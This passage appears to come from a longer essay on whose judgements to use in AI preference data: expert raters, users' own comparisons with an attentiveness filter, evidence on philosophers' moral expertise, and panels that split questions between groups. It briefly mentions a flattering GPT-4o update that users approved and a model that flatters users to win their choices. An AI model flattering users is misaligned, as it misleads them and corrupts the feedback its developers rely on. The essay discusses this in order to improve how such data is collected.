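Having experts judge every comparison is expensive. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take about 8,300 hours, which would cost $2.1 million with experts paid $250 an hour, or $100,000 with raters paid $12. Experts are also hard to recruit even with enough money, because few people have the right knowledge and most of them already have jobs.

A small pool also gives each expert's personal habits more influence. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) describes attempts to make an AI model match the judgements of nine experts who evaluated proposals. Some experts were much harder to match than others. Giving the model their criteria and reasoning did not consistently help, which suggests the experts could not put all of their judgement into words. A developer who hires one expert may therefore get that person's standards rather than the profession's.

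Hiring more experts reduces the effect of individual differences, but not of habits that a profession shares. Doctors who could face a complaint for bad advice may favour answers that send the user to a doctor. The developer could ask doctors only whether an answer is medically accurate, and ask somebody else how cautious it should be. A pharmacist trained in one country may mark down an answer that follows another country's guidelines. Recruiting from several countries would help with this.

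Developers can also use experts' time more selectively. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes having several AI models label texts and sending experts only the cases where the labels differ. The experts' decisions go into a codebook, a written guide that the models apply to many other texts. This is much cheaper than having an expert check every label. But if all the models miss the same mistake because the text is polished, their labels will match and no expert will see it.

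### Users as raters

Users know things about their own requests that experts don't. Someone who asks for a condolence note knows the recipient and whether a draft sounds like something they would write themselves. Users also have to live with the assistant's behaviour, which gives them some claim to influence it. Paid crowdworkers who rate responses to other people's prompts have a weaker claim on both grounds.

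In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose collecting preference data from users' own comparisons. ChatGPT already shows some users two answers and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li call users "the best experts" on answers to their own prompts, but point out that users have no incentive to choose carefully. A developer can't easily test users with comparisons whose better answer is already known, because the users choose the prompts.

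Their solution is to take the two answers from different AI models, A and B, where A is usually better. Careful users should then choose A more often than users who click at random. The formula is

P(user chooses A) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

where μ is how often a careful user would prefer A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses A in about 37 of 50 comparisons, while a user with an η of 0.2 does so in about 27. An algorithm estimates each user's η, and the developer discards the data from the least attentive.

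The developer needs a separate estimate of μ because a user who chooses A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6, or mostly guessing with a μ of 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating it by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs.

The test of the method used 400 simulated users, who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. Discarding the 20% of users who seemed least attentive improved the assistant trained on the data. Its win rate against the original model rose from 63% to 67% in one test, from 67% to 68% in another, and by six percentage points in two more. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference.

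The simulation shows that the method can remove random clicks, but the simulated data had no bias shared across users. If model A flatters people more than model B, a user who always falls for flattery will choose A very often and look highly attentive. A careful user who writes in a language that B handles better will look inattentive, and the filter may discard their choices. The main analysis assumes that μ is the same for everyone. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when it isn't, which could help with the language problem but not with flattery.

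A more basic objection to relying on users is that people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Someone with a headache can tell whether an answer about paracetamol is clear, but not whether the dose is right. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also points out that the preferences people reveal through their choices may be misinformed, harmful, or adapted to their circumstances. Users' approval of the flattering GPT-4o update shows how misleading such choices can be. Relying on users also leaves out the preferences of other people affected by a response, such as a former partner who receives a manipulative message that the user was delighted with.

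A developer can answer part of this objection by asking users only what they can know. Users could say right away whether an answer addressed their question, and a week later whether the advice had helped. The developer would still need fact checks and limits on harm to other people.

Pooling everyone's choices also weakens the argument that users deserve a say, because a person whose preference always loses to the average has little influence despite being consulted. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM dataset, argues that combining people's preferences in one reward model serves some users better than others and can erase minority views.

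### Are there moral experts?

A representative panel would be a strange choice for moral questions if some people reliably knew the answers. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises the question of who would be the moral expert that AI should learn from. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral experts exist.

In the mid-twentieth century, several leading British philosophers thought that their subject gave no guidance on how to live, as Singer recounts in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015). A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and so can't be true or false. C. D. Broad thought that ethical theory could no more teach people to act rightly than the mathematics of a golf ball's flight could teach them to play golf.

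Singer had argued the opposite in *Moral Experts* (1972). He wrote that good intentions aren't enough because moral decisions can be difficult. Someone who wonders whether to eat meat must learn about farming and animals' capacity for suffering, combine those facts with moral principles, and allow for the bias that comes from liking meat. A person who knows moral arguments well and has time to think should therefore reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

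Critics reply that philosophers disagree and that nobody can tell which of them are the experts. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects both arguments but still has doubts about moral expertise. In his view, moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and use. He adds that autonomy and democracy give philosophers reason not to want others to defer to them.

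Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, takes a position between Singer's and the sceptics'. A "strong" moral expert knows which moral position is correct, while a "weak" one knows the main positions and can work out what follows from each. Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers are well placed to be weak experts, and that even if some group were better at finding the correct position, there would be no generally reliable way to identify that group.

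A philosopher could notice that an answer about eating meat misstates utilitarianism or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. That is a good reason to hire philosophers to check arguments, but it doesn't give their opinion on whether eating meat is wrong more weight than anyone else's.

Experiments also give little reason to expect philosophers' verdicts to be more stable. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the dilemmas affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts.

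A follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. All participants rated saving five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a track where it would kill one person. Half also rated saving them by pushing someone in front of the boxcar, and the other half by dropping someone into its path through a trapdoor.

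Among all participants who saw the pushing version, 45% rated pushing and switching as morally equal when pushing came first, but only 24% did so when switching came first. The size of this effect did not differ significantly between philosophers and other academics. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 56% rated their two cases as equal in one order and 26% in the other. The shift was smaller among the other philosophers (52% and 42%), but that difference could be due to chance.

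Wording had a large effect too. Participants chose between saving some people for certain and taking a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, and 32% when the same options described how many would be saved. Half of the participants were told to reflect and had to wait before answering. They took roughly twice as long as the other half, but order and wording influenced them just as much.

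In a later experiment, reported in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of misleading framing. Overall, the framing influenced both moral philosophers and lay people. The effect was smaller for philosophers, but not significantly. In one scenario, about diverting a shark, describing the outcome as five people saved or one person killed had a significant effect only on lay people. Horvath and Wiegmann consider this a genuine advantage for philosophers, but the evidence is weak because this was one of five scenarios, and a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ.

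Philosophers may still be good at analysing arguments. Developers can randomise the order of comparisons so that order effects don't consistently favour one moral position. They have less control over wording because users write the prompts.

### Mixed panels

A panel of experts and lay raters could combine the experts' knowledge with the lay raters' sense of what is useful, but a simple majority vote makes poor use of the experts' knowledge. If one expert who is right 80% of the time replaces one of the nine lay raters in the earlier example, the majority's accuracy on polished wrong answers rises from 38% to only 47%, much lower than the expert would achieve alone.

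Coyne therefore recommends assigning different questions to different groups of raters instead of pooling their votes. For an answer about paracetamol, pharmacists would judge the dose and users would judge whether the explanation was clear. A representative panel could decide whether the assistant should take sides on a contested question. Each group would have its own instructions and its own rules for handling disagreement.

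Under this plan, somebody must decide how much each judgement counts, for example when comparing an accurate but cold answer with a kind but slightly wrong one. Coyne acknowledges this problem but replies that a single overall preference also contains such a weighting. Under the usual method, each rater decides privately how much accuracy matters. With separate judgements, the developer has to choose the weights openly and can set a minimum standard, for instance by rejecting any answer with a dangerous dose before considering its tone.

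People with relevant experience may also be given more influence without being named as experts in advance. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, 2024) describes a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, in which an AI model interviews people about their values in a particular situation and participants vote on which values are wiser. On a question about abortion, values from women who had sought abortion advice ranked highest. About 89% of participants thought the final result was fair, even if their own value had not won.

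However, those votes record how wise a value seems to participants, who might choose it because it is well phrased. Developers could test this by having participants vote on the same values in plainer words. The voting method suits moral questions better than medical ones, because participants could choose the wrong dose and still think the result was fair.
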